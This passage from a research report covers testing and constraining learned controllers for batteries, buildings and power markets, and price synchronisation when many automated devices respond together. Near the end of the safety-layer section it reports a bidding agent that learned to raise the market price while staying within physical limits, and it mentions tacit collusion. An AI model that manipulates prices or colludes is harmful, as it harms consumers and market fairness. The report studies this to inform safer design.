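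Charging at the price cap is easier to prevent. Karimi explains that software preparing for a spike may bid to buy energy at almost any price, and then has to pay A$20,300 if the spike comes early. A limit on the purchase price would prevent this whatever the forecast.

Earlier events had different causes. *With the benefit of hindsight* (WattClarity, 2024) describes how South Australia's batteries began the evening of 30 July 2024 almost full but used nearly half their energy after the first period of high prices had ended. In January 2026, the batteries entered a four-hour price spike about 90% full, and Renew Economy reports that they were running out soon after 8 pm. They had less than 1.5 hours of storage on average, so no policy could have covered the whole spike.

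### The policy's own effect on the price

The June evening also shows what goes wrong when a simulator replays recorded prices. At 7.50 pm, the market needed only 16 MW of capacity priced above A$5,000, according to the AER. Suppose a simulated policy had saved enough energy to sell 100 MW in that interval. The replay would credit it with more than A$41,000 for five minutes of output. In the real market, the first 16 MW would have replaced the expensive offers and brought the price below A$5,000.

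Training on a replay of recorded prices teaches a large battery's controller to wait for price spikes that the battery's own sales would end. The Belgian simulator has this flaw because it pays the recorded price however much the plant sells. An optimiser that treats prices as given has the same flaw. Either method can include the seller's effect on prices, but the developer then has to model how rivals would bid.

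### Tests on past data

A policy should first be tested on a period that the developer has not used to train it or to choose between versions. In the Belgian experiment, the policy that relied on price levels did extremely well in the years used for selection but failed in later ones. The developer should split the data by date, because randomly sampled test days fall between training days with similar weather and fuel prices, which makes the test too easy.

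Testing on a held-out period reveals whether a policy has memorised old price levels. It is a weak test for rare events, because a year with one price spike cannot show whether the policy waits too often. Reusing the same weeks does not add evidence. Chen, Kuo and Ou drew 20 two-week windows from 50 days of data before the lockdown. They are right not to treat these as independent, since only three could fit without overlapping.

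Replaying old prices can test a policy for a small battery, but it is not enough for a building, because the building's records cover only what happened after the old controller's actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) defines off-policy evaluation as estimating the value of a new policy from data collected under a different one. A common method gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did.

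Suppose the old controller preheated a house on a random 10% of days, and the new one would preheat it on half of all days. Each recorded preheated day counts five times when estimating the new policy's savings. If 100 recorded days include ten preheated ones that each saved €2, and the other days saved nothing, the estimated saving is €1 a day. If a broken sensor caused a €20 loss on one of those ten days, the estimate drops to −€0.10. If the old controller never preheated, its records can't be used to estimate the new policy's savings.

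Off-policy evaluation can reject a clearly worse policy before it controls any equipment, but it is least reliable for policies that differ most from the one that produced the data. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) tested controllers trained on good data that covered few actions. Standard methods such as SAC, which can overrate actions missing from the data, did much worse than methods that stay close to the recorded behaviour. An evaluation that relies on the same faulty value estimates would fail to reject such a policy. Ali and colleagues therefore compare the critic's predictions with the actual returns, and discard its value estimates if the error is too large.

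### Stress scenarios

In a stress test, a developer deliberately changes the conditions, for example by removing all spikes from a year, doubling their number, freezing a sensor, delaying the forecast or holding wind output near zero for two days. The attack on price forecasts is a stress test aimed at the optimiser's weak point. Testing combinations matters most, because a policy might cope with any one change but not with several at once. On 21 June, cold weather, little wind, restricted imports and depleted batteries coincided.

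Stress tests reveal failures that do not appear in past data, but only in scenarios that somebody thought to test. They show how much a policy would lose in a scenario, but not how likely that scenario is. Their results also depend on the simulator. Su and colleagues warn that errors in a grid model can lead to unsafe actions even if the policy met every limit in the simulation.

### Running in parallel without acting

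In shadow running, the policy receives live data and recommends actions while the existing controller stays in charge. This catches missing data, late messages, software crashes and absurd recommendations. Ali and colleagues ran their cooling agent this way on 104 units and found a practical flaw in their first version, which took 112 seconds to start.

Shadow testing cannot show what would have happened if the policy's recommendations had been followed. Suppose a shadow policy recommends selling a battery's only MWh at 6 pm for A$300. The existing controller keeps the energy, so the battery is still full at 8 pm, and the shadow policy recommends selling again for A$8,689. Adding up the two sales gives A$8,989 from a single MWh. A developer can correct this by tracking the charge the battery would have had. How much a room would have cooled is harder to track, which is why Ali and colleagues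 conclude that only an active pilot can show whether their agent beats the old controller.

### A small pilot with a fallback

A pilot lets the policy control a few devices, with a simpler controller ready to take over, and reveals problems in the physical equipment. Mulayim and colleagues report that in the Indiana trial, for example, sensors gave conflicting readings and the heating system did not always carry out the chosen action, which added noise to the controller's training data.

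The fallback needs a clear trigger. Ali and colleagues' design withdraws control from the agent when its measured rate of violations reaches 60%. That threshold is lenient, and the agent can qualify for control after five hours, which does not cover a full day. An operator must also approve each unit before the agent can move its valves. A fallback limits further damage but cannot undo earlier decisions, so one that took over an empty battery at 7.35 pm on 21 June would have had nothing to sell.

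A short pilot will often miss the events that matter most. In the example with 50 evenings a year and a 4% chance of a spike on each, a three-month pilot has a 60% chance of seeing no spike. A policy that always sells early would then look better than one that waits.

### Monitoring after release

After release, the operator compares incoming prices, forecast errors and profits with those seen in testing. The operator can also calculate what a simple rule would have earned on the same days. If both the policy and the rule do badly, the market has probably become harder, but if only the policy does, it probably needs retraining. These comparisons can catch gradual changes, such as the rise in midday prices that Leitch describes.

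Monitoring cannot prevent the first loss. NEMPulse alerted its subscribers at 7.35 pm on 21 June, when the three highest-earning batteries already held less than a quarter of their charge. Retraining is also risky because the new version is a different policy that has not passed the earlier tests. Ali and colleagues' agent learns every night, and the new version replaces the old one if it scores well on held-out Sundays. The operator can restore the old version by copying a file, but new versions are not piloted before they take over.

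All these tests examine one agent at a time. A pilot might show that one battery earns more by holding energy back until late evening. If all of South Australia's batteries then adopted the same policy, they would offer less energy early in the evening, and Karimi expects prices would stay high for longer. When the late price spike came, the batteries would all sell at once and could end it within minutes.

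## Can a learned policy be kept within physical limits?

Testing can estimate how often a policy will break a physical limit, but software can also enforce limits while the policy is running. The most reliable method is a safety layer, which corrects the policy's actions at every step. It keeps a battery, building or power line within its limits if its model of the physical system is accurate, but it does not stop the policy from raising prices.

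### Which limits apply, and how strictly

Besides respecting the limits on battery charge and power, room temperature and line loading, a policy has to keep the local network's voltage close to its nominal value, for example within 5%. Charging a battery lowers the voltage nearby, and discharging raises it.

A designer can easily enforce limits on an action by restricting the range the policy chooses from. Limits on the resulting state are harder to enforce. For example, the voltage at the end of a street depends on every house along it. Su and colleagues see this kind of problem as the main difficulty in training safe RL for power systems.

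A constrained Markov decision process assigns a cost C to breaking a limit and sets a budget d. The policy must maximise expected total reward while keeping the expected total of C at or below d. In *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate a home in Wellington, New Zealand, where C is the number of degree-hours outside the comfort range and d is 2 a day. A house that is comfortable for nine days and 5 °C too cold for four hours on the tenth averages exactly 2 degree-hours a day, so it meets the budget.

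A chance constraint is stricter, because it caps the probability of exceeding the budget, for example at 10%. An instantaneous constraint allows no violation at any step. Su and colleagues say that most limits in power systems are instantaneous. The table compares four ways to enforce them.

| Method | When the limit holds | What it assumes about the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | No guarantee | Only that the training simulator is realistic |
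| Lagrange multiplier | On average, if training succeeds | Only that the training simulator is realistic |
| Safety layer | At every step, if some allowed action exists | Accurate equations for the effect of each action |
| Fallback to an optimiser | At every step, if a feasible plan exists | Accurate equations and usually good forecasts |

### Penalties and multipliers

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy breaks a limit. As in the genetic algorithms' scores, a penalty that is too small makes it worthwhile to break the limit. But in RL, a very large penalty makes it hard for the agent to learn about ordinary trades. At €1 million per MWh above a line's rating, for example, a single violation in training would outweigh everything the agent earns.

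Yuan and colleagues trained a PPO agent with fixed penalties for discomfort and for an electric car that was less than 80% charged at departure. Across five training runs that differed only in their random seeds, the home spent between 333 and 5,448 hours of the year outside the comfort range. In one run the agent left the car undercharged every day, while in the other four it broke the comfort limit instead.

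A Lagrange multiplier, λ, is a penalty that adjusts itself during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (average cost − budget))

Suppose the penalty λ is €0.50 per degree-hour, the step size α is 0.1 and the budget is 2 degree-hours a day. If the policy averages 3 degree-hours a day, λ rises to €0.60. If it then averages 1, λ falls back to €0.50. The penalty settles when the policy averages 2 degree-hours a day, so single days can still exceed the budget. The method needs no equations for the grid while the policy runs. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (2024) describes its use for voltage control where the network model is incomplete.

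Yuan and colleagues show that constraining the average shortfall does not guarantee that each week stays within budget. In a test without a safety layer for the car, 65% of weeks exceeded the budget with a multiplier on the average shortfall. Tightening the budget to allow for variation between weeks cut this to 9%, below the 10% target. Even then, the car left with less than 80% charge on 205 days of the year, because the budget allowed an average shortfall of 5 percentage points a day.

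### The SafeOR-Gym benchmark

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight safe RL algorithms on nine planning problems from industry and the power sector. Four adjust a multiplier, and the others use adaptive penalties or restrict each training update. None adds its own safety layer, although the simulated environments correct some impossible actions.

Almost all the problems involve no uncertainty, so an exact solver can find the best result that respects every limit. Ramanujam and colleagues count a problem as solved if an algorithm comes within 35% of that result with a violation score below 25. The score adds up penalties for breaking limits, and its units differ between problems.

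One problem is unit commitment, or deciding which generators run in each hour. The test covers five generators over 24 hours. The table shows five of the eight algorithms.

| Algorithm | Cost above the optimum | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO (a relative of PPO) with a multiplier | 10.7% | 9.19 |
| FOCOPS, which restricts each update | 11.7% | 0 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 51.2% | 153.06 |
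| DDPG with a multiplier | 70.9% | 108 |
| P3O, PPO with a penalty | 181.9% | 0 |

At least one algorithm also solved the grid storage, inventory and compressor maintenance problems. In the grid storage problem, several algorithms scored below 0.1 for violations on a small network with three batteries, but DDPG scored 120,440.

No algorithm solved the raw-material blending problem or either of the two batch-scheduling problems, and every algorithm scored at least 71 for violations on all three. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to on/off decisions and to equations in which a small change can suddenly make an action infeasible. Training relies on gradual improvement, which works badly in such cases.

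The result most relevant to dynamic pricing appears only in the appendix. An air separation plant, which makes liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon, must choose its hourly output over a week of changing electricity prices. All eight algorithms broke the storage or delivery limits, with scores from 11,748 to 28,864. An exact solver has an advantage when nothing is uncertain, but an algorithm that cannot respect these limits with perfect forecasts is unlikely to do so with poor ones.

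### Safety layers

A safety layer replaces the proposed action with the nearest allowed one, a step known as projection:

safe action = the allowed action a that minimises (a − proposed action)²

Suppose a 10 MWh battery holds 9 MWh and stores 95% of the energy it takes from the grid. It has room for 1 MWh, so it can accept about 1/0.95 = 1.05 MW for an hour. If the policy proposes 5 MW for that hour, the safety layer cuts it to 1.05 MW.

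With several devices, the layer has to divide the correction among them. Suppose the policy's proposed action discharges two batteries at 4 MW and 3 MW through a line rated at 5 MW. The total is 2 MW too high, and the nearest allowed point is 3 MW and 2 MW, which cuts each battery by 1 MW. Its squared distance from the proposed action is 1² + 1² = 2, compared with 2² = 4 if the whole cut came from one battery.

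The nearest action isn't always the cheapest. If wear costs €5 per MWh in the first battery and €20 in the second, running them for an hour at 3 MW and 2 MW costs €55, while 4 MW and 1 MW would cost €40 and stay within the same limit.

Some limits also require looking ahead. The car in Yuan and colleagues' study has a 70 kWh battery and gains about 10 percentage points an hour at full charging power. To leave with 80%, it must hold at least 50% three hours before departure. Their safety layer calculates this minimum at every step and raises the charging power if the car would otherwise fall below it.

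In the test with perfect forecasts, the home spent 104 hours of the year outside the comfort range with the layer and 877 hours without it. The car never missed its target with the layer, but missed it on 122 days without it. The layer raised the annual cost by 8%, from NZ$3,025 to NZ$3,273. The multipliers stayed at zero throughout training with the layer, so the layer was mostly responsible for keeping the policy within its limits.

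A safety layer can also run more often than the policy. In the home battery tests in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, the controllers chose new settings every 15 minutes, while the safety layer checked the limit on the grid connection every five seconds, so it could react if someone turned on an oven in between.

However, projection makes learning harder. For the nearly full battery, proposals of 2 MW and 5 MW both become 1.05 MW and earn the same reward, so the agent gets no signal that 2 MW was closer to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing". A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction. At €10 per MW, the penalty would be €39.50 for the 5 MW proposal and €9.50 for the 2 MW proposal.

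### A safety layer for a virtual power plant

Stanojev, Mitridati and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Bidding of Virtual Power Plants*, combined a projection with such a penalty. A virtual power plant is a group of small generators, batteries and customers that one company trades as a single plant. Theirs is connected to a modified version of the IEEE 13-bus network, a standard test model with 13 connection points. The plant has three generators with a combined capacity of about 2 MW, and its customers' demand is based on measurements from 20 British households, scaled up to suit the network.

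Every hour, a DDPG agent chooses a price and a quantity to bid. A safety layer, called the shield, uses the power flow equations to find the nearest quantity that keeps every generator, line and voltage within its limits. The simulated market then clears, and an optimiser divides the accepted quantity among the generators.

Stanojev and colleagues compared three versions over 500 simulated days. The amounts in the table are euros per day.

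| Version | Market revenue | Buying undelivered power | Internal costs | Remaining profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 162,819 | 67,164 | not reported | – |
| Shield | 157,970 | 0 | 93,927 | 64,043 |
| Shield and penalty | 154,594 | 0 | 93,052 | 61,542 |

The agent without limits sold more than its plant could deliver, and had to buy the difference at 20% above the market price. It failed to deliver about a third of what it sold, by value. This comparison overstates the shield's benefit, because the reward for that agent counted only market revenue. An agent that paid for undelivered power during training would have had a reason to bid less.

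With the penalty, the agent learned to stay within the limits on its own. The shield intervened often during training but hardly at all in testing, whereas the agent trained without a penalty kept relying on the shield. Stanojev and colleagues conclude that the penalty improves both optimality and safety, but in their table it lowers profit by about 4%. The benefit is that the policy would probably still behave well if the shield failed under similar conditions.

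Further tests used other mixes of equipment and a different pattern of demand. The original plant earned €44,558 a day, and adding a battery raised this to €56,756. When renewable plants that cost nothing to run replaced all three generators, the daily figure was €88,681, or €45,505 if the agent had no forecast of their output. These amounts are useful only for comparison with one another, because the generators cost €4 to €5 per kWh to run, far more than real ones.

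A policy that behaves well in training can still need a safety layer afterwards. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) trained an agent to keep enough energy in batteries for a local grid to survive being cut off from the main network. With the full safety layer, the largest shortfall in charge was practically zero. Without the part of the layer that guards against a cut-off, the same agent fell short by up to 0.40 in testing, compared with 0.67 for an agent trained without the layer.

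### Falling back to another controller

A projection fails if no allowed action exists. If homes behind a 5 MW line are drawing 6 MW and the batteries there are empty, no battery setting will bring the line within its rating. A projection also cannot scale down a decision such as opening a switch. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates each proposed switching action one step ahead and rejects it if a line would exceed its rating, so the system needs another action to take instead.

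*Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) puts a supervisor between the agent and the equipment, with fixed rules for overriding the agent. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes an ordered list of fallbacks: stop safely, return to a recent safe state, search again for an allowed action, and call a person. It also recommends reporting how often each is used, because a robot that constantly stops is safe but useless. For a battery, stopping usually means doing nothing, but a heat pump that stops in January will soon break the comfort limit.

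An optimiser is a natural fallback because it treats limits as constraints, but it can still break them when its forecasts are wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' simulation, an optimiser using model predictive control spent 103 hours outside the comfort range with perfect forecasts. This rose to 1,443 hours when temperature forecasts were typically off by about 1.3 °C and the solar and price forecasts also had errors. The optimiser also left the car undercharged on four days because it assumed an 8 am departure every day. The safety layer's formula uses the actual departure time, which a real household would have to supply.

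The optimiser was still 18% cheaper than the learned policy with its safety layer. The layer could correct an optimiser's actions just as well as a learned policy's, but Yuan and colleagues did not test an optimiser with the layer, which might have been both cheap and safe.

### When the model is wrong

A safety layer guarantees that a policy stays within physical limits only if the layer's model matches the real system. Suppose the meter on the 10 MWh battery reads 9 MWh when the battery holds 9.4 MWh. The layer would allow charging at 1.05 MW, which would overfill the battery by 0.4 MWh unless the battery's own electronics stopped it. If the layer assumed the higher figure, it would allow only 0.63 MW, so protecting against meter errors means giving up some trading opportunities.

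Local networks are harder to model. Suppose the voltage is at 103% of nominal and the limit is 105%. If the layer assumes that each MW of discharging adds one percentage point, it allows 2 MW. If the true effect is 1.5 points, the voltage reaches 106%. An internal limit of 104% would allow only 1 MW and keep the voltage at 104.5%. *SAVER* (2021), a safety layer for voltage control, assumes that the properties of every line are known and uses simplified power-flow equations. It leaves such margins to future work.

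The correction can make an action less safe, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) notes for control systems in general. Suppose the layer's model shows a district exporting 4 MW over a 5 MW line, but operators have since switched the network and the district is importing 6.5 MW. The learned policy proposes discharging a battery there at 2 MW, which would bring imports down to a safe 4.5 MW. The layer calculates that exports would reach 6 MW and cuts the discharge to 1 MW, leaving the line overloaded at 5.5 MW.

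Controllers can learn about the network while operating it. The controller in *Robust Online Voltage Control with an Unknown Grid Topology* (2022) starts with no information about how the lines connect and rules out layouts that do not fit its measurements. In a simulation of a 56-bus network from Southern California Edison, it soon learned enough to keep the voltage within limits. A follow-up, *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023), proves that the voltage reaches safe levels within a finite time, but violations can occur before then.

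Another approach is to learn the safety layer itself. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety filter without an accurate model of the system. The filter's structure still allows a formal certificate of safety, and in numerical tests it gave better safety guarantees than conventional filters.

### Feasible bids that raise the price

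The agent trained by Stanojev and colleagues learned to raise the market price while staying within every physical limit. In one evening hour, the market would have accepted its bid at any price from €0.50 to €8 per kWh, because the next rival bid was €8. The agent learned to bid higher within this range, and in most test runs it raised the price that all sellers received. With renewable plants, it also bid to keep prices high.

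The shield could not prevent this because it corrects only the quantity, not the price. Adding more physical limits would not help. Generator B in the auction example at the start broke no physical limit by holding back 10 MW, so a projection would leave its bid unchanged. It would also leave each bid unchanged in a case of tacit collusion.

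## What happens when many automated controllers respond to the same price?

When many controllers respond to the same price, choices that make sense individually can create a new peak in the cheapest hour, a jump in demand when a cheap period begins, and prices that swing up and down. For example, ten car chargers can each pass their own safety layer's check and still overload the transformer they share. New local peaks have appeared in field trials, but researchers disagree about how large they are likely to be once most homes respond.

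Suppose ten neighbours each need 14 kWh for their cars, or two hours at 7 kW, and electricity is cheap from 10 pm to 6 am. Spread evenly over those eight hours, the charging would draw 17.5 kW. If every charger starts at 10 pm, together they draw 70 kW for two hours and nothing for the next six. Each household pays the same either way, so none has a reason to wait. Under a flat tariff, the cars would start charging at different times as people came home.

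At national scale, the speed of the change in demand is also a problem. About 143,000 chargers of 7 kW starting together add 1 GW almost at once, and power plants have to match it. *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), a study for Great Britain's grid operator, National Grid ESO, estimates that electric cars there would draw over 200 GW in the late 2030s if they all charged together. Without smart charging, only about one in eight would charge at the evening peak, drawing up to 25 GW. A shared price signal can remove that spread. The study names half-hourly price steps and cheap periods programmed into devices as possible causes of sudden jumps in demand. A companion report from NESO, as the operator is now called, recommends examining whether time-of-use tariffs can work in a half-hourly market once up to half of demand responds to price.

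### When the next price depends on the last response

In the street example, the price is fixed in advance. In a real-time market, demand also changes the price. Suppose demand is 100 − b × price, where b is the number of MW that customers cut when the price rises by €1. The operator expects demand to stay as it was, and each additional MW costs €1 more to generate. The next price then equals the last demand:

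next price = 100 − b × last price

The price can stay constant only at 100/(1 + b). Measuring each price by its gap from that level gives:

next gap = −b × last gap

Because of the minus sign, a price that is too high leads to one that is too low. The gap shrinks only if b is below 1.

| b | Steady price | Successive prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 60, 70, 65, 67.5, 66.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 60, 40, 60, 40, 60 |
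| 1.2 | 45.5 | 50, 40, 52, 37.6, 54.9 |

If each additional MW costs €c more, the condition becomes b × c < 1. Customers with b = 0.5 keep the price stable on a normal day when c is 1, but they make it swing on an evening when supply is tight and c is 3.

Automation raises b because software can react to every price change, while most people ignore small ones. In *Show Me the Money! A Field Experiment on Electric Vehicle Charge Timing* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025), payments led electric car owners to cut charging in peak hours by 49%. The working paper estimates that charging responds to price about ten times as strongly as ordinary household consumption. If ordinary customers had b = 0.12 and automated ones b = 1.2, the price would stop settling once about 81% of customers were automated.

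Changing the price more slowly also helps. If b = 1.2 and the operator moves the price only halfway towards the level set by the last demand, the price goes from 50 to 45, then to 45.5, and stays there. In this model, halving each change raises the limit on b for stable prices from 1 to 3. But while the price lags, customers pay more or less than their electricity costs to supply, and someone has to cover the difference.

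### Price volatility under real-time pricing

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, prove a general version of this condition for curved supply and demand. They use elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1%. Their θ is the largest value, across prices, of the elasticity of demand divided by the elasticity of supply. If θ is below 1, the price settles. In the example above, this ratio equals b at the steady price.

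Random changes in demand also keep disturbing the price. Roozbehani and colleagues show that the average relative change in supply from one interval to the next is at most C/(1 − θ), where C depends on the size of the disturbances. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the limit from 2C to 10C. A similar limit applies to price changes. These are upper limits, so changes in a real market could be much smaller.

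The price can still settle when θ is above 1. It does so in one of the paper's examples, where θ is 2, because part of the demand does not react to price. For the same reason, putting a small share of customers on real-time prices should not destabilise a market, but the risk grows when a large share responds.

Better forecasts help only to a limited extent. Roozbehani and colleagues let the operator forecast demand from several past intervals instead of only the last one. In their simulations, this could calm small disturbances with θ up to about 3. But once θ exceeded about 1.05, it could not make the price settle from every starting point.

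The theory assumes that customers submit no bids and that the operator learns how they react to a price only after setting it. This fits a five-minute market in which home devices react to published prices. It fits a day-ahead market less well, because retailers can include the expected reaction in their bids.

### Simulations with many agents

Learning agents can spread out their demand if the price they train on rises with their total demand. Chung and colleagues gave each simulated household its own deep RL agent and calculated the price from the total load, with surcharges above certain thresholds. They used consumption data from more than 1,000 real homes. The ratio of peak to average load fell by about 12%, and the variance of the load fell by 11%. Each agent saw only the price and its own household's appliances when it acted, but a trusted third party could pool the households' information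 during training.

An agent trained alone on recorded prices does not get this experience, so every copy learns to charge in the hour that was usually cheapest.

Identical agents have particular trouble splitting up between options. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this in a general setting with two services, A and B. Nine agents received the same news that A was working again, and none could see the others' choices. A could complete six jobs and B two, so the best split would have completed eight. When all nine chose A, they completed six and left B idle. Some randomness helps even when every agent has correct information. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 81%, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

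The effect also depends on the share of households that respond. *Prosumer Synchronisation Risk* (2026) simulated local networks in the Bern region. In the simulations, time-varying tariffs flattened the load when 30% or 70% of customers had them. When all customers had a time-of-use tariff, a new peak formed at the start of the cheap period. When all had real-time pricing, a peak formed in the morning instead.

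### Measurements from real cars and networks

*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest experimental evidence. It randomly assigned 202 electric cars in Alberta to three groups. One group received 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home in off-peak hours, which cut the variable price by about 19%. A second group received the same amount for all home charging but let software choose the times. The control group kept a flat price.

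Few neighbours in the region have electric cars, so the researchers grouped the cars in tens behind imaginary transformers with limits of 12 to 24 kW. They added typical household demand and measured the energy drawn above the limit.

| | Cheaper off-peak charging | Central control |
|---|---|---|
| Overload in peak hours | −70% | −66% |
| Overload in off-peak hours | +133% | No significant change |
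| Highest load, compared with control group | +24% | −17% |

Cheaper off-peak charging mainly moved the overload into the night. Total overload across peak and off-peak hours rose by about a tenth, and the highest load, which determines how large a transformer has to be, rose by almost a quarter. Real neighbours' cars may also follow more similar routines than the cars in these groups, which would make their charging overlap more.

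A British trial suggests that overnight electricity demand can overtake the evening peak once about 30% of homes have an electric car. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, recorded charging in 96 homes, where a company's software aimed to charge cars during the cheap hours between 11.30 pm and 5.30 am, and fed the data into simulated networks of 120 and 205 homes. A new peak formed at around 1 am. At its highest, it was 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak, depending on the network.

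*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews six field studies of electric cars, five of which found a new peak in demand. In Danish meter data, 76% of overloads occurred during the cheap night hours, with loads up to 50% above a transformer's rating. The exception was in Utrecht, where public chargers followed day-ahead prices plus a network charge that depended on how heavily the local transformer was loaded, and congestion fell from 1.6% to 1.3% of the time.

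Home batteries can have the same effect. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reports that in a British trial with 708 installations in low-income households, imports peaked at 2 am, about 40% above the earlier evening peak. Many of the devices in these trials followed timers or fixed schedules, but a learned policy that reliably found the cheapest hour would create the same peak.

### Forecasts that include the response

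Wholesale prices could prevent much of this bunching if they rose in the hours when cars charge. Retailers have a reason to anticipate the charging, because a retailer that ignores it buys too little power for the cheap hours and pays extra for the shortfall. If retailers bid for the additional power, those hours become more expensive in the day-ahead auction, which reduces the savings from charging then.

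Hirth simulated 100 German homes, half of which had a car that followed the hourly price and could sell power back. One version used recorded 2025 prices. The other let prices respond to 9.5 million such cars across the country. The table shows the change in the local network's peak, adjusted for growth in electricity consumption.

| Simulated case | Prices fixed | Prices respond |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | +260% | +5% |
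| Chargers of 22 kW instead of 11 kW | +549% | +8% |
| Half as many cars nationally, same number locally | +260% | +42% |
| A quarter as many cars nationally, same number locally | +260% | +78% |
| German power system of 2035 | +264% | +43% |

Of the 38 simulation studies that Hirth reviewed, 34 fixed prices in advance, so they probably overstate the peaks that automated controllers would create in a country where many homes use hourly tariffs. In Hirth's own model, when half of homes have a battery, the peak rises by 83% if prices are fixed in advance but falls by 6% if prices respond to demand.

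Adjusting for consumption understates the remaining problem, because a transformer has to carry the whole load. In the base case, the cars add 18% to consumption, so the actual peak rises by about 24%. The result is also much worse for a suburb that adopts electric cars earlier than the rest of the country, since the national price barely reacts to one suburb. In another model with responsive prices, which Hirth cites, cars still add up to 40 GW in single hours across Germany.

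Hirth assumes that retailers predict the response correctly, but reports anecdotal evidence that they don't today. Prediction is especially hard when the devices are identical. Suppose two night hours each have 60 GW of other demand, the price in euros equals total demand in GW, and a fleet of batteries needs 20 GWh. If retailers expect all the batteries to charge in the first hour, the prices are €80 and €60, so they all charge in the second. If retailers expect them to charge in the second hour the next night, the prices are reversed and they all charge in the first.

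An even split would make both prices €70, but then neither hour would be cheaper, so the price alone would not produce the split. If only a tenth of the batteries changed hours each night, 2 GWh would move and the fleet would reach the even split in five nights. A retailer that controls the batteries directly can schedule half in each hour.

Even accurate forecasts do not help when a time-of-use tariff charges one low price all night. Every hour costs the same, so software that starts as early as possible still starts when the low price begins.

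### Spreading the load on one street

The street of ten cars shows what other remedies can achieve. Each car still needs 14 kWh between 10 pm and 6 am.

| Arrangement | Highest charging load |
|---|---|
| Every car starts at 10 pm | 70 kW |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 70 kW |
| High charge for drawing more than 3.5 kW | 35 kW |
| Random start between 10 pm and 4 am | 23 kW on average from midnight to 4 am, but often more |
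| Four groups, starting two hours apart | 21 kW |
| One controller spreads charging over eight hours | 17.5 kW |

A price that rises with a home's own peak makes each car charge more slowly, but it does not stop the cars from starting together. In a Swedish simulation that Hirth reviews, with every car electric, charging by the hourly price raised average local peaks by 73%. Adding a monthly fee based on each home's peak cut the increase to 10%. In a randomised Dutch trial with 600 households, a permanent charge on use above 5 kW had no effect on the combined peak of ten homes. When the charge applied only from 5 pm to 2 am, charging moved to after 2 am, and the new overloads outweighed the relief earlier in the evening.

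In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charge point to wait, by default, for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and a remote operator must be able to adjust the maximum. The owner can cancel the delay each time.

This rule slows the jump in demand without lowering the peak. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW start at the same time, they add 700 MW. A ten-minute random delay spreads this into a rise of 70 MW a minute, and a 30-minute delay into 23 MW a minute. But if each car charges for two hours, all of them are still charging when the last one starts, so demand still rises by 700 MW. The same regulations require charge points to come with preset charging hours outside the peak periods, the last of which ends at 10 pm on weekdays. If many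 manufacturers choose 10 pm as the start, the preset hours will themselves cause a jump in demand.

Randomising over several hours lowers the peak, but it works better for a city than for a street. In the street example, each car has a one-in-three chance of charging at any moment between midnight and 4 am, so there is a 44% chance that at least four of the ten are charging, which takes the load to 28 kW or more. With 1,000 cars, the number charging would usually stay within about 30 of the average of 333.

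Giving groups different cheap periods avoids this element of chance. Hirth cites a simulation of a South Australian network in which a single cheap period starting at 1 am overloaded 34 of 56 transformers when every home had an electric car, compared with five under a flat tariff. Staggering the start times avoided the overloads. The groups have to be mixed within each street, because ten neighbours with the same start time would still draw 70 kW together. The retailer also has to decide who gets the late slot, which is inconvenient for a nurse on an early shift.

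### Central coordination

Central control achieved the best results in Alberta. Owners entered a departure time, and the software charged the cars assigned to each imaginary transformer in turn. Owners overrode it in 44 of 5,743 sessions. However, 20 of the 70 cars under central control left the experiment, compared with nine of 70 in the group with cheaper off-peak charging. Nine of the 20 left after login problems between the charging app and Tesla, so the difference may reflect faulty software more than dislike of outside control. Assuming that the missing cars behaved like those in the control group reduced the estimated benefit only slightly.

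Coordination can also leave charging companies in control of the cars. Samende and colleagues propose that the local network operator give each company a capacity limit based on past demand and current network conditions. The company would earn the most by keeping its cars' demand between 40% and 70% of that limit, and would earn a further reward for spreading demand more evenly. The researchers have not yet tested the scheme in live operation.

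Research on general-purpose AI agents also supports having one party set priorities. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, clinic appointments, group bookings and a queue for software changes, but none involved electricity or a market price. Teams produced worse group outcomes in all four settings. With the computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that could not.

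The agents often failed in the opposite way from car chargers, by not acting. When teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen members, the share that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. With an added team leader instructed to rank jobs by value, teams with four and eight users did better than the single agent. The clinic needed stricter booking instructions instead. These results suggest that letting home controllers exchange messages would not be enough without a rule for who goes first.

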